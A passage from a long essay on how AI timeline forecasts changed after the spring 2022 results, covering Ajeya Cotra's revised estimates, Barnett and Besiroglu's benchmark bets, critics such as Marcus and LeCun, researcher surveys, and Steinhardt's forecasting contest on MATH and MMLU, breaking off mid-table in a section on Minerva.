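Cotra had come to think that an AI could do AI research without being able to learn new skills efficiently, because programming is unusually easy to learn from records. Public code is plentiful, and companies have more of their own and could also record their engineers' keystrokes. Much of the reasoning behind a program is also visible in its code, whereas a biology paper leaves out most of the thinking and failed experiments that led to it. She expected models to learn new skills efficiently eventually, but only after less efficient coding models had sped up AI research.

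Training compute grows in proportion to the effective horizon, so this change could move the date substantially. Shortening the horizon from three hours (about 10,000 seconds) to one second would cut the compute needed by a factor of 10,000 and bring TAI ten years nearer. Cotra's own shift was smaller because she moved only part of her probability to short horizons.

#### Scaled-up language models

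Even the least demanding of her anchors for a brain-sized network had assumed that transformative AI would take more than a larger GPT-3. She had spread its effective horizon evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between about one second and 1,000 seconds, with a midpoint of 32 seconds, while GPT-3's horizon was about one second. In 2022 she gave explicit weight to the possibility that a language model of roughly brain size, with a little further training by trial and error, would be transformative. That would take about a thirtieth as much training as the middle of the old range, and bring the date nearly four years closer.

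She had thought of this in 2020 but had not considered it important. It mattered more once her forecast required only an AI that could do AI research. She said she took larger language models more seriously mainly because she had made an old idea explicit, rather than because of PaLM.

#### Money and feedback

Cotra's 2020 forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithms extended past trends. She now thought it was better to model how progress depends on investment in research. If AI products became profitable before TAI arrived, companies would put more money into chips and algorithms, and both would improve faster than past trends implied. Early AI systems could also take over some of the research.

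This argument alone could account for the whole ten-year revision. Tom Davidson, whose research Cotra credited, published a version of her model in 2023 that included AI's contribution to its own improvement. According to the 2026 retrospective in Astral Codex Ten, his version moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

But Cotra was surprised that companies were not yet doing much with language models. She had expected personal assistants that could write emails or do simple shopping, and coding tools that excited people more than Codex seemed to. She counted the absence of such products as a reason to forecast a later date for transformative AI, since either the models were less impressive than they looked or it was hard to turn their abilities into useful products.

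One of Cotra's readers attributed the lack of products to the companies' fear of a scandal instead. If so, the lack of products was weak evidence about the models. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* similarly predicted that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. According to a later note in the essay, this was its most important mistake, because the popularity of ChatGPT frightened those companies into releasing their own models. In August 2022, though, the feedback that Cotra expected from profits had hardly begun.

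#### The results themselves

Two of her seven reasons came from watching AI systems, and she gave both modest weight. Her 2020 model had assumed an 80% chance that the methods of the time would produce TAI if developers scaled them up by a large but not astronomical amount. Progress had not stalled in the two years since. If there was a 30% chance of seeing a stall by 2022 in the case where those methods would fall short, the absence of one would raise her confidence in them only to about 85%.

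She also knew that models had scored higher on some benchmarks than forecasters expected, as Chinchilla had on MMLU. Her own method gave no predictions to compare with these scores, and she joked that it left her asking how good a mouse would be at coding if it had been bred for that over millennia. She considered the fast progress "some update" towards an earlier date, but was unsure how much and thought she might be giving it too little weight.

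The last reason for the revision was an error in Cotra's earlier estimate that a dollar bought 10^17 floating-point operations in 2020. Three corrections (factors of 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5) raised this figure nearly tenfold. By the formula above, they account for almost two and a half years, or a quarter of the whole revision, and a reader could have found the error without seeing any new AI systems.

Cotra thought the reasons for an earlier date were much stronger than the reasons for a later one, which included an adjustment for Chinchilla. She still rejected some claims that people with shorter timelines often made. She put the chance that developers could train TAI for less than ten billion dollars at about 15%, and she did not expect a sudden jump when somebody discovered the core of intelligence. A reader asked whether the ability to automate AI research might be such a core. Cotra answered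 that coding models already did a little of a researcher's work, and that she expected them to take on more and harder parts of it, perhaps quickly, but without a sudden jump.

### Pressures on the forecast

Cotra distrusted her own numbers. She called putting numbers on timelines "kind of insane and stressful", and thought that psychology caused much of the variation in people's figures. She also had a reason to change her view too slowly, because a large revision would make people think less of her 2020 report, while a small one left open the chance that she had been right.

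She saw at least as many pressures in the other direction. Most of her friends felt intuitively that advanced AI was near, and many had staked their careers on its risks. Her own career choices since 2020 also looked better if TAI was coming sooner. For two years people had told her that her timelines were too long and almost never that they were too short, although most economists and AI researchers would probably have called them too short. She admitted that she had been less curious about their objections than she should have been. She also spent most of her time imagining worlds in which AI advanced quickly and hardly any imagining worlds in which it advanced slowly.

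It's hard to say which way these pressures pushed her on balance, but her acknowledgements suggest the social ones deserve attention. She credited Carl Shulman, a researcher on the future of AI, with helping her towards three of the four reasons that came from further thought. She also thanked Paul Christiano, Daniel Kokotajlo and Davidson, among others, for ideas. She may simply have learned from well-informed colleagues, and each argument can be checked without knowing who suggested it. But somebody who spends two years talking mainly to people who expect TAI soon will hear more arguments for an early date than for a late one, even if every argument is sound.

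One reader noted that Cotra, MIRI's researchers and Metaculus users often reached similar medians through very different arguments. The reader found all the arguments inconclusive and thought everybody could easily be wrong together. Cotra agreed that much of the value of such forecasts, at least within her community, came from exposing more detailed disagreements. She also wanted to convince outsiders that TAI "really could be soon". The exact median made little difference to her own work, because her career plans looked about as good on either forecast, and a lack of staff to find and assess projects, more than a lack of money, limited spending on AI risk.

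### Readers who had expected the results

Some people were less surprised than Cotra because they had been predicting this kind of progress since 2020. One was the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, a prominent defender of the scaling hypothesis, the idea that simple neural networks keep gaining abilities as developers give them more parameters, data and compute. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern looked back at the two years since GPT-3. Many readers at first found GPT-3 disappointing because its gains on tests were only moderate for its enormous size. Half a year later, researchers were saying they had expected it, and by 2022 they found the gains from scale so obvious that they dismissed them as mere engineering. Gwern's summary was that "the curves have not bent" and that "it is still May 2020", the month OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper.

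Gwern expected many similar developments by 2024, including convincing generated video, nearly solved speech recognition, routine training runs costing ten million dollars, and perhaps a breakthrough in automated mathematical proof. So a reader could see the spring results as on trend and still believe the trend was extremely fast. Gwern also listed things that could interrupt the trend, such as an economic downturn or a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. After an invasion, Gwern wrote, one could discard forecasts of AGI by 2029. Cotra's model left out events that might halt AI research, and one of her readers thought regulation might add as much as twenty years to the timeline.

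Gwern admits that nobody in June 2020 expected diffusion models, the kind of network that DALL-E 2 uses as its decoder, to become the standard method for generating images so quickly. So a believer in scaling could expect image generators to improve with more compute without knowing which design would improve or when.

DeepMind's Flamingo drew a similar response in late April 2022. Flamingo answers questions about pictures after seeing a few examples, and on many tests it beat models trained on thousands of times more task-specific data. One commenter on LessWrong asked whether this wasn't mostly in line with expectations. Another agreed that "the last two years have basically gone about how people expected", referring to people at OpenAI and DeepMind who expected AGI in the second half of the 2020s. This commenter added that Cotra and Christiano, whose timelines were about thirty years,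 had also predicted such progress.

That addition matters more than the original claim, because if people who expected AGI in 2027 and people who expected TAI in 2050 had both predicted models like Flamingo, their arrival was poor evidence for choosing between the two views. But the commenter was working from memory, and apologised for not looking up the interviews and posts containing the predictions. They may have remembered a vague expectation of progress as a forecast of what actually happened.

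Another LessWrong commenter, who had largely adopted the dates in Cotra's 2020 report, was tired of being told to shorten them after every new result. The commenter objected that no one could know which way to revise the forecast without first asking what the commenter had expected. The commenter had, however, been astonished when OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, succeeded with a standard learning method, and had spent over a year finding a better explanation of how AI learns. Since then, the commenter had seen reason for only one other change of that size, which was adopting Cotra's dates.

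A reply in the same discussion tried to describe what evidence would distinguish Cotra's 2020 view from a much shorter timeline. Both views predicted steady improvement at tasks that take a person seconds or minutes. They differed on whether a model that mastered short tasks would then be able to plan over weeks with little extra training. Progress from short tasks to long ones with unexpectedly little extra training would therefore favour the shorter timeline. But Cotra's model also predicted some progress of this kind and did not specify how much to expect by 2022, so readers had no agreed way to tell whether progress had exceeded its prediction. One participant counted the growing benefit of chain-of-thought prompts in larger models as weak evidence for an early date.

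### Alexander's comparison with earlier breakthroughs

Comparing the new systems with older ones gave Scott Alexander doubts about the April revision. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten on 18 April that the Metaculus crowd had "used up half our remaining AI timeline", because its date for weak AI had gone from about twenty years away to about ten. But he could think of four or five developments in the previous decade that had seemed just as exciting.

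If forecasters halved the time remaining after every such development, four more would reduce ten years to about seven months. Forecasters who expect a breakthrough about every two years should already have accounted for the next one, and should revise their forecasts only when breakthroughs come sooner or are larger than expected.

The April fall can be defended against this comparison in two ways. Chinchilla, PaLM and DALL-E 2 all appeared within about ten days, so the crowd was reacting to three results rather than one. The crowd may also have been correcting an earlier mistake. Its date had drifted later during 2021, and if forecasters had given GPT-3 too little weight as their excitement faded, an ordinary breakthrough in 2022 could have reminded them of what they already knew. Alexander did not claim to know whether the systems were ordinary, and his count of four or five was an impression.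 The count is still a good reason to ask anyone who cites the spring's results what was different about them.

### Whether the earlier forecasts were at fault

If the trend was foreseeable, as people who call the results predictable believe, then perhaps their earlier timelines were too long, and a large correction was overdue regardless of what happened in spring 2022.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had rejected biological anchors before any of the four systems appeared. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, he expected advanced AI earlier than Cotra did, and thought researchers would find a cheaper route to it before developers could afford hers. Her estimate was therefore, in his view, at best a loose upper limit. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) called the timelines of Open Philanthropy and much of the effective altruism movement bad, and said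 they had reached these beliefs by invalid reasoning and then used them to direct funding. He asked readers to check this account before he built a fuller criticism on it.

One defence of Cotra's forecast was that critics had mistaken its median for a prediction. An insurer's tables might give a woman of 52 in 1990 an even chance of living to 2020, but that doesn't mean the insurer predicts she will die that year. Cotra's median of 2050 likewise left room for a much earlier date. This is a fair answer to people who quoted only "2050", but her other probabilities could still be wrong. Her 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, for example, could be much too low.

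A predictable trend also doesn't show by itself that the long timelines were wrong. Two people can agree on how quickly training runs will grow and disagree about whether TAI needs 10^28 FLOP or 10^37. Each new model on the trend line fits what both of them expected. Cotra's three most important changes all lowered her estimate of the training needed, and she had made them mostly by rethinking what an AI researcher has to be able to do. Someone with better arguments could have made the same changes in 2020, but progress along the trend line could not have given her a reason to make them.

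The objection is stronger against her estimate of how fast algorithms improve. Her main source gave a halving time of 16 months, which she lengthened to two or three years in 2020. None of her seven reasons directly changed that rate, although the argument about investment implied that progress would speed up. A reader of the August post asked whether she still used two and a half years when newer data suggested about one. Marius Hobbhahn, another AI forecaster, also used data from the two years since her 2020 estimate to argue that algorithms were improving faster. According to Astral Codex Ten, he thought the model was overconfident because it treated such rates as single fixed numbers.

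Under Cotra's 2020 assumptions, closing the gap of nine orders of magnitude between GPT-3 and her short-horizon anchor takes about 23 years. With the 16-month halving time and her other assumptions unchanged, it takes about 18 years, and with a 12-month halving time, about 16. A forecaster who doubted Cotra's reason for assuming slower progress could therefore have moved the date five to seven years earlier in August 2022 without considering Chinchilla, PaLM, DALL-E 2 or Gato.

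## The view that the results said little about how near AGI was

On 9 April 2022 two AI forecasters, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, offered to bet up to $1,000 against the LessWrong post that had called for a "fire alarm". They thought its forecast of dangerous AI within three to seven years was strongly overstated, and they worried that it would push leaders of the effective altruism movement into something hasty. Barnett and Besiroglu gave no argument for longer timelines. They listed seven milestones that they thought an AI close to AGI would find very easy, and bet that no more than one of them would happen by the deadline:

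- A model scores over 80% in every one of the 57 subjects of MMLU.
- A laboratory uses more than 10^30 FLOP, or computing worth $1 billion, to train a single model.
- A model scores over 90% on MATH without using a calculator or running programs.
- A model solves over 80% of the competition-level programming problems in APPS, with one answer to each.
- An AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students.
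- A robot washes dishes, unloads them from a dishwasher and stacks them in a cabinet, without breakages and at close to human speed.
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

They offered two deadlines at different odds, and one person accepted each.

| Deadline | Barnett and Besiroglu's stake | Opponent's stake | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | $500 | $500 | Tomás B. |
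| 1 January 2030 | $500 | $1,500 | Nathan Helm-Burger |

They could lose $500 or win $1,500 in the 2030 bet, so they would come out ahead on average if they had more than a 25% chance of winning. Helm-Burger needed to be more than 75% sure that at least two of the milestones would happen.

### Objections to the bet

Several readers pointed out that these odds did not contradict the post. Its author had given dangerous AI a probability of just over 30%, which did not commit him or her to giving two of the milestones a probability of 75%. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so the author ought to think them much more likely than 30%. That is true, but it may not justify a probability as high as 75%. Even if the author were certain that two milestones would happen in the 30% of cases where AI becomes dangerous, reaching 75% overall would require a 64% chance in the other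 cases, where AI progress is slower.

The even-money bet for 2026 was a fairer test, and the fire-alarm author said they would probably take it, although they thought only the MMLU and APPS milestones were likely to be met. But the bet covered less than four years, while the author's window extended to seven years.

Another objection was that money is worth little to someone who expects a catastrophe. If Helm-Burger won, he would get back his $1,500 plus $500 after nearly eight years, a return of about 4% a year. One reader thought an index fund would do better, and that a person who really expected disaster would rather spend the money on preventing it. A sceptic loses nothing by making such an offer and can look calm and reasonable.

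Readers suggested that the sceptic should pay up front and collect a larger sum later if the world survived. The economist Bryan Caplan had already made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Barnett and Besiroglu had offered to replace the long bet with a series of two-year contracts. Helm-Burger didn't mind the terms, because he mainly wanted to show that he took his beliefs seriously. He was betting on frightening progress by 2030, and the money would still be useful to him if that was all that happened.

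So the small number of takers is weak evidence of how many people believed in short timelines. One reader later wondered whether it meant that what LessWrong users said differed from what they believed. Barnett's kinder explanation was that few of them had looked closely enough at the benchmarks to see how easy they were.

### Why Barnett thought benchmarks said little

Soon after making the 2030 bet, Barnett put his chance of losing it above 50%. He had taken the bet only because the odds made it worthwhile. Some readers concluded that if he thought AI might be winning mathematical olympiads and driving cars within eight years, he must have short timelines too.

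He disagreed because he saw a huge gap between doing well on a handful of benchmarks and reshaping the economy. He wrote that AI had been doing well on benchmarks since 2012. By his account, whenever AI mastered one, researchers usually made a harder one that came a little closer to measuring general intelligence, so a high score mainly showed that a new test was needed.

This argument depends on what an AI has to do to transform the world. People who expect a fast takeoff think a program that can rewrite its own code could soon become superintelligent, so an AI that excels at programming and mathematics may be nearly enough. Barnett thought AI would first have to automate a wide range of work, most of which looks nothing like an exam. He and Besiroglu chose benchmarks because both sides could expect high scores before AGI arrived.

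A critic of the bet objected that if AI reached most of these milestones by 2026, it would have done so only 14 years after AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the boom in neural networks. The critic asked what specific ability an AI would still lack for transformative work such as AI research if it could invent a method for solving an unfamiliar mathematical question. Barnett answered only that AI would pass each benchmark well before it reached AGI, which left open the main question in the dispute. A skeptic who doesn't name a missing ability to watch for can say the gap is large after every new result.

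### How Barnett changed his mind

In June 2022 a language model scored far higher on MATH than forecasters had expected. Barnett lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to about 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet. At those probabilities he would break even on both bets on average. For the 2030 bet, a 25% chance of winning $1,500 balances a 75% chance of losing $500.

But he shortened his median forecast for AGI by only a few years. He had relied on other people's descriptions of the MATH problems as competition problems, and when he downloaded and read them for the first time, he found that many needed only a standard formula. The earlier record of 6.9% also came from a version of GPT-2, an old and small model, so a much larger one was bound to do better. He concluded mainly that the test was easy, rather than that language models were good at mathematics.

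A commenter who expected to win the bet against Barnett thought he should have revised his views further. The commenter argued that if the old record was so low because nobody had tried a bigger model, then the models of April 2022 already had much of the ability that the new score reflected, and Barnett had underestimated them. Barnett answered that he had already believed language models could solve simple problems of this kind. The commenter offered to bet again at the same odds, with a harder test in place of MATH. Barnett declined because he knew of no other good dataset and regretted being careless with the first bet.

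By November Barnett thought he would probably lose, and on 5 December he published his revised forecast. His *Updating my AI timelines* (2022) dates TAI to the first year that the world economy grows by more than 30%, or to an event of comparable significance. This is almost the same standard as Cotra's, because an economy that doubles every two and a half years grows by about 32% a year. His median was now 2047, and his single most likely date was about 2035.

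He gave six reasons, in this order:

- Language models found long chains of reasoning less difficult than he had thought.
- He had built a forecasting model of his own, and its median came out at 2037.
- He had thought more about how AI could speed up AI research.
- He had underestimated the returns to scale, and the chance that companies would soon spend $10 billion to $100 billion on training.
- Almost everyone else was moving to shorter timelines, apart from people whose timelines were already short and a few others.
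- He now expected regulation to delay TAI by 3 to 10 years instead of 20.

Barnett did not list Chinchilla, PaLM, DALL-E 2 or Gato, though the first two may have influenced his reason about scale. ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released a few days earlier, impressed him more than any other system, but he did not credit it with major new abilities. He had tried several versions of GPT-3 and got incoherent or superficial dialogue. He realised from ChatGPT that he had been bad at writing prompts and that the underlying model was stronger than he had thought. The commenter had told him something similar about MATH in the summer.

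Daniel Kokotajlo described a similar pattern among Metaculus users in a comment quoted in Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023). He wrote that people often revise their forecasts because they have rethought the arguments, but tend to do so when a striking result reminds them of the question. He himself had returned to the weak-AI question in April and May 2022 after ignoring it for about two years. If this was common, the spring's results could have prompted large revisions without being strong evidence for them.

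Barnett's fifth reason is the weakest. He said he had allowed for a bandwagon effect, but it's hard to know how much to allow when the people he was following may have been following one another.

### The end of the bet

Barnett conceded the bet on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, though he had not clearly lost yet. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the milestone required more than 80% in every subject, and he doubted GPT-4 had achieved that. He also thought it far from certain that anyone would soon spend a billion dollars to train one model. But he expected to lose eventually and didn't look forward to years of people declaring victory early. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December 2023.

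Barnett also reexamined the milestones and decided that the bet was bad even for someone with medium or long timelines.

| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| MMLU | Scores were on course to pass 90% within a few years, and guessing alone gives 25% |
| Training run | Compute was doubling every six months, which would easily pass the threshold |
| MATH | About 80% of the problems needed little mathematical insight |
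| APPS | Programs could pass all the tests without being correct |
| Olympiad gold medal | He had relied on a description that may have exaggerated the difficulty |
| Dishwashing robot | Probably still a good prediction |
| Tesla | Most people drive well over 100,000 miles in their lives, so the distance was not very long |

A little arithmetic would have revealed the problem with the training-run milestone. Doubling every six months for three and a half years multiplies compute by 128. At constant prices, an $8 million training run would become a $1 billion one. The alternative threshold of 10^30 FLOP was much safer, since even 128 times PaLM's compute falls short of it by a factor of about 3,000, but meeting either threshold was enough to lose the milestone.

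His criticism of MMLU goes too far. A model that scores 80% by guessing when it doesn't know the answer still knows 73% of the answers, which is a lot. One reader pointed out that 80% is also far above the average human rater's score. Barnett's bet was unwise because scores were rising quickly, whether or not 80% was impressive.

According to one LessWrong reader who looked back at the bet, AI later met all the benchmark and mathematics milestones but had not yet met the dishwashing robot or Tesla milestones. This fits Barnett's view that success on tests doesn't necessarily lead to success in the physical world. It doesn't show that the tests were uninformative about AGI, since most intellectual work doesn't involve physical tasks like these.

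### Two events, two medians

A reader told Barnett that he now had to accept the fire-alarm forecast, because the bet was supposed to test it and he had lost almost three years early. Yet Barnett's median was still 2047. He answered that people used "AGI" for very different events, and gave dates for two of them.

| Event | Earlier median | Later median |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores very highly on college exams | about 2030 | 2025 |
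| AI radically transforms human life | about 2070 | 2047 |

The exam date depends almost entirely on what AI can do, so seeing better models moved it directly, by about five years. The date of transformation depends on other things as well:

date of transformation = date when AI is able to do it + delay before it happens

Regulation or a war could lengthen the delay. Better exam results bring the first date nearer but aren't evidence of how long the delay will be, so they can't justify a large change in the overall forecast by themselves.

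Yet Barnett's date for transformation moved by 23 years, more than four times as far as the exam date, which moved by five. His reasons from December explain most of the difference. He had cut the delay from regulation by 10 to 17 years, which together with the five years from the exam date makes 15 to 22. Medians don't add up exactly, and he had other reasons, such as faster spending, but the calculation shows that changing one's mind about politics can move a forecast of TAI further than changing it about AI.

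The possible delays also explain why his median was twelve years later than his most likely date. He thought there was a good chance of no major delay and a transformation in the 2030s, but any delay would push the date later, and he gave a 15% chance to being fundamentally wrong about the subject. He would bet weakly on TAI before 2039 if there were no coordinated delays or unrelated catastrophes and he was not fundamentally wrong.

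His reader still had a point, because if winning the bet would have been evidence against short timelines, losing it had to be evidence for them. But Barnett had thought from the start that he would probably lose the 2030 bet, so losing should have changed his view only a little, and less than winning would have.

In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander makes a distinction like Barnett's, between AI's abilities and the speed of their adoption. He gives a 50% chance that by 2034 AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He separately forecasts the "diffusion gap" before AI actually does half of that work, and gives an even chance that it will be shorter than ten years. Personal computers took about twenty years to spread to most jobs after becoming invaluable for them, but Alexander thinks AI could spread faster, partly because it might organise its own adoption.

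### The argument that something was missing

Barnett accepted that larger models would keep passing tests, but Gary Marcus doubted that making networks larger would ever produce general intelligence. In a May 2022 essay on Gato, he called this approach "Alt Intelligence" because it aimed to solve problems in ways that had little to do with how people think. He pointed to mistakes in Gato's captions for ordinary photographs and didn't believe that a bigger version would become reliable.

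At the end of that month Elon Musk wrote that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it would not arrive by then, and proposed five tests. Marcus would lose if AI passed three of them. The tests were explaining what is going on in a film, answering questions about a novel's plot and characters, cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert, and turning mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

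These tests are closer to real tasks than most of Barnett and Besiroglu's, and so harder to judge. People could argue for a long time about whether an AI has understood a novel, whereas a benchmark gives a score. Only the kitchen test requires a body, so an AI could win the bet for Musk without doing any physical work. Someone who shares Barnett's view of the economy could therefore expect Marcus to lose and still expect TAI to be decades away.

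Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave a more technical reason for doubt in a position paper that June. He argued that besides predicting the next token, as a language model does, an intelligent agent needs a world model, which predicts the consequences of possible actions, and a way to search those predictions for a good plan. He thought the world model should predict an abstract description of what will happen and leave out unpredictable details, as a driver expects the car ahead to turn without picturing every leaf on the trees behind it. In his view, larger language models would not acquire these abilities by themselves, so he proposed a different design.

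The parts LeCun said were missing are much like the ones that the fire-alarm author thought researchers already had. EfficientZero, the author's template, already combined them in video games. LeCun and the author therefore partly agreed about what an AI would need, but they disagreed about how hard it would be to make the same design work outside a video game, where nobody has written down the legal moves or the score. None of the four systems of spring 2022 was an attempt to do this, so PaLM's scores were poor evidence about how hard it would be. LeCun's argument didn't give a date either, because a missing part might take two years to build or thirty.

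A reader of Barnett's December post, who also gave significant weight to AGI never arriving, held a similar view and made more specific predictions. The reader thought language models manipulated symbols without understanding them. The reader expected them to remain useful for brainstorming and templates, but to lose track of anything that needed much context and to be unable to carry out tasks on their own. The reader complained that, at the end of 2022, no version of GPT could even order a USB stick online.

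The reader was answering another LessWrong user, who had published a detailed story in 2021 about how AI would develop up to 2026. This user expected the USB errand to work fine by 2024. They said that if 2026 looked roughly like the story, they would conclude that AGI was very near, and asked what the reader would say then. They also asked what a lack of "true understanding" would look like from the outside. If an AI without understanding could do everything in the story, then those tasks did not require understanding, and a forecaster who cares about the economy could ignore whether the AI had it.

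### What machine-learning researchers thought

Surveys of researchers can show whether the spring's results changed opinion in the field. In four surveys, AI Impacts has asked the same question about when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, defines this as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each researcher gave three points on a timeline. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the date at which the average probability reached 50%.

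The surveys also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same event.

| Survey | Responses analysed | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance that all occupations can be automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

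Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the 2022 date as 2059, while *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the report of the 2023 survey, gives 2060. Either way, the date moved by no more than two years between 2016 and the summer of 2022, when all four systems had already appeared. A separate survey in late 2019, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), also found a date of 2060. Between 2016 and 2022, the researchers' 10% date even moved later, and their date for automating every occupation moved 26 years later.

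Answers to other questions in the survey make it doubtful that many respondents had carefully considered what the spring's results implied about AGI, even though the survey appears to show that the people who knew the field best had seen the results and thought they revealed little about it. Alexander compared the two surveys' forecasts for 32 smaller milestones, such as writing a school history essay or winning at poker. By his count, the 2016 researchers had put six of the milestones too early and six too late, a very good result. The 2022 researchers had put nine too late and none too early.

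Some of the nine had already happened. A program had beaten leading poker players in 2019, but the researchers surveyed in 2022 expected this in 2027. Alexander's judges thought that ChatGPT, which came out about three months after the survey closed, reached five milestones that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

Alexander suspected that many respondents were choosing a number of years that sounded reasonable instead of a date. Somebody who calls a problem "about six years away" in both 2016 and 2022 has moved the date six years later without noticing. The typical milestone moved three years later over that period, halfway between keeping the same date and staying the same number of years away. This habit doesn't explain the main result, though. If respondents had always put high-level machine intelligence 45 years away, they would have said 2067 in 2022, but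 they said 2059 or 2060.

The wording of the question changed the researchers' answers far more than six years of AI progress did. In 2016, their dates for when AI could do every task and when it could automate every occupation were 77 years apart. Many of them worked on narrow problems in computer vision or robotics and may never have thought about either date before. Their steady answers are therefore only weak evidence that the spring's results were unimportant.

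The researchers' forecast date did move earlier once the public could use the new systems. In the October 2023 survey, which came after ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date was 12 or 13 years earlier than in 2022, and by December 2024 it had moved another five years earlier. Metaculus users had made most of their revision by the summer of 2022, more than a year before the researchers' shift appeared in a survey.

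Barnett's median for TAI and the 2023 survey's date for high-level machine intelligence are both 2047 only by coincidence. The researchers surveyed were asked to assume that science continues without disruption, while Barnett included delays from regulation and catastrophes. If the researchers had included such delays, their date would presumably have been later than his.

The forecasts may also have changed between surveys partly because different people answered. AI Impacts invited authors from two conferences in 2016 and 2022, but from six conferences and journals in 2024, when only 10% of the people it contacted responded. According to Portfolio, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less, which could make the survey's forecast dates too late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026)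 warns of the opposite bias, since surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

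## Whether progress had outrun what forecasters expected

Few people who say they were surprised by an AI result, or that they saw it coming, wrote down their expectations beforehand, so their claims are hard to check. Several groups did record forecasts for the MMLU and MATH benchmarks. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned the first of these forecasts in 2021. Steinhardt (2022) reported in the abstract of a talk, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, that scores on MATH had risen much faster than the forecasters predicted.

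### The 2021 contest

Steinhardt ran his contest in August 2021 on Hypermind, a site that pays people for accurate forecasts. He asked forecasters to predict the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. MATH and MMLU test language models. Something Something v2 tests whether a program can recognise what happens in a video, and the robust version of CIFAR-10 tests whether it can label small photographs altered to fool it.

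Forecasters gave a probability distribution for each date, and the scoring rule rewarded honest probabilities. On some questions Hypermind limited how wide the distribution could be, so very uncertain forecasters could not always express their full uncertainty. The prizes were small, at $5,000 per benchmark for all four years. Steinhardt counted 60 to 70 participants, so the average was about $20 per person for each date. Lifland (2022) reports in *Personal forecasting retrospective* finishing 70th out of 146, so the contest as a whole may have drawn more people than any one question did.

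| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score by 30 June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, robust version | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Both language results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, the ranges that should contain the outcome nine times out of ten. Both vision results fell inside, one a little above the forecast and the other a little below. If the forecasters had been well calibrated and the four results independent, the chance of at least two misses would have been

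1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 5%

But the MATH and MMLU results were not independent. A forecaster who underrated language models would probably have been wrong about both, so the two misses may reflect a single mistake. They are stronger evidence that people underrated language models than that they underrated AI in general.

The MMLU forecast had failed long before June. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt 2022) lists Gopher at 60.0% on 8 December 2021, four months after the contest began. Chinchilla reached 67.5% on 29 March 2022. The panel had expected 63.4% by June 2023, and at the same rate of increase its forecast would have reached Chinchilla's score in early 2024. Chinchilla was therefore nearly two years ahead of the panel's schedule, as anyone checking the forecasts in April 2022 could have seen.

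### Minerva and the score on MATH

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from American school competitions, covering seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. In one problem, Tom has a red marble, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones, and the task is to count the different pairs he can choose. The answer is seven, made up of six pairs of different colours and one yellow pair. Only the final answer counts, and it must match the correct one exactly.

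To see how hard the test was for people, Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 problems each to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got eight right. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 right and missed the other two because of small arithmetic errors.

The best AI score was 6.9%. It came from a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and extra training on mathematics exercises. GPT-3, more than a hundred times larger, scored 5.2% without that training. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40% if the trend continued. Their GPT-2 scores reproduce this figure. The score rose from 5.4% at 0.1 billion parameters to 6.9% at 1.5 billion, or about 1.3 points for every tenfold increase in size, so another 33 points would take about 26 tenfold increases:

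1.5 × 10^9 × 10^26 ≈ 10^35

Nobody could build such a model. Hendrycks and colleagues, who included Steinhardt, concluded that large gains on MATH would probably need new algorithms.

#### How Minerva did it

Google published Minerva on 30 June 2022, the day the first forecasts came due. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen et al., 2022) describes how Google made it by training PaLM further on scientific papers and on web pages that contain mathematical notation. Formulas had often been removed from earlier collections of web text. The largest version of Minerva was trained on 26 billion tokens of this material, about 3% of the amount of text used to train PaLM.

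Minerva used chain-of-thought prompting, with four solved examples and no calculator. Lewkowycz and colleagues had it attempt every problem 64 times and took the most common final answer. This helps because correct solutions reach the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. If a model solves a problem correctly 30% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over 20 wrong answers, 64 attempts will give the right answer about 19 times and each wrong answer only about twice.

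| Model | Score on MATH |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 with extra mathematics training, the 2021 record | 6.9% |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 8.8% |
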